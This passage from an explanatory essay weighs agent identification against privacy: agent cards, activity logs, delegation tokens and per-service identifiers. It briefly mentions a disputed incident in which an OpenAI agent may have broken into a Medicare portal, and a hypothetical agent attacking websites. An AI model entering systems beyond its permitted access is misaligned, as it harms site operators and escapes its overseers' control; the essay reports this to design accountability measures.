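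Better records could have settled the argument over whether the agent broke in. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote. If the agent's card named the log store and how long it keeps records, an investigator would know what to ask for, though OpenAI would still have to hand over the logs.

### What identification costs in privacy

A website could respond to such incidents by refusing every agent that doesn't identify itself. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the risk this would pose to the people behind the agents.

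Her main worry is that different services could link an agent's visits to one another and then to its user. Instructions to an agent can reveal even more than browsing history. An airline might see from browsing history that someone looked at flights, but the agent's instructions could also tell it that the user has a certain medical condition, can't pay more than a certain sum, and is flying to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about.

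Flanagan also points out that people want to identify agents for different reasons, including liability, security and better service, and that each reason requires different information. A service can sometimes check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. When the refund agent asks the courier to trace a parcel, the courier needs proof that the request comes from the shop and concerns a parcel the shop sent. It doesn't need the complaint or the name of the employee on the case.

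This conflicts with the Coalition for Secure AI's advice to keep the chain of delegation visible in credentials and logs. Its tokens identify the user as well as the agent. This is sensible inside one company, because an investigator has to know which employee started a case. But if the same token goes to a courier, an airline or a government website, each receives an identifier that it could match with the ones the others receive.

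The shop can keep the full chain in its own log and send outside services only a signed statement that it takes responsibility for the request. The outside version of the card would then need only the shop's name, a statement that the caller is an AI agent, what the agent may do on that site, and a contact who answers day and night. The shop could also give the agent a different identifier for each outside service, so that the courier and the payment company couldn't compare records.

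The drawback is that honest services would also find it harder to warn one another about a bad agent. If refund-agent-07 began attacking websites, each site would see a different identifier and might not realize that the others had the same problem. The sites could still compare the company's name. That would have been enough in the Medicare case, where the portal's operator needed to know that the agent was OpenAI's and how to have it stopped, but not who had set its task. An agent that works for one private person has no company name to compare, and a name that let websites warn each other about the agent would also let them track that person.
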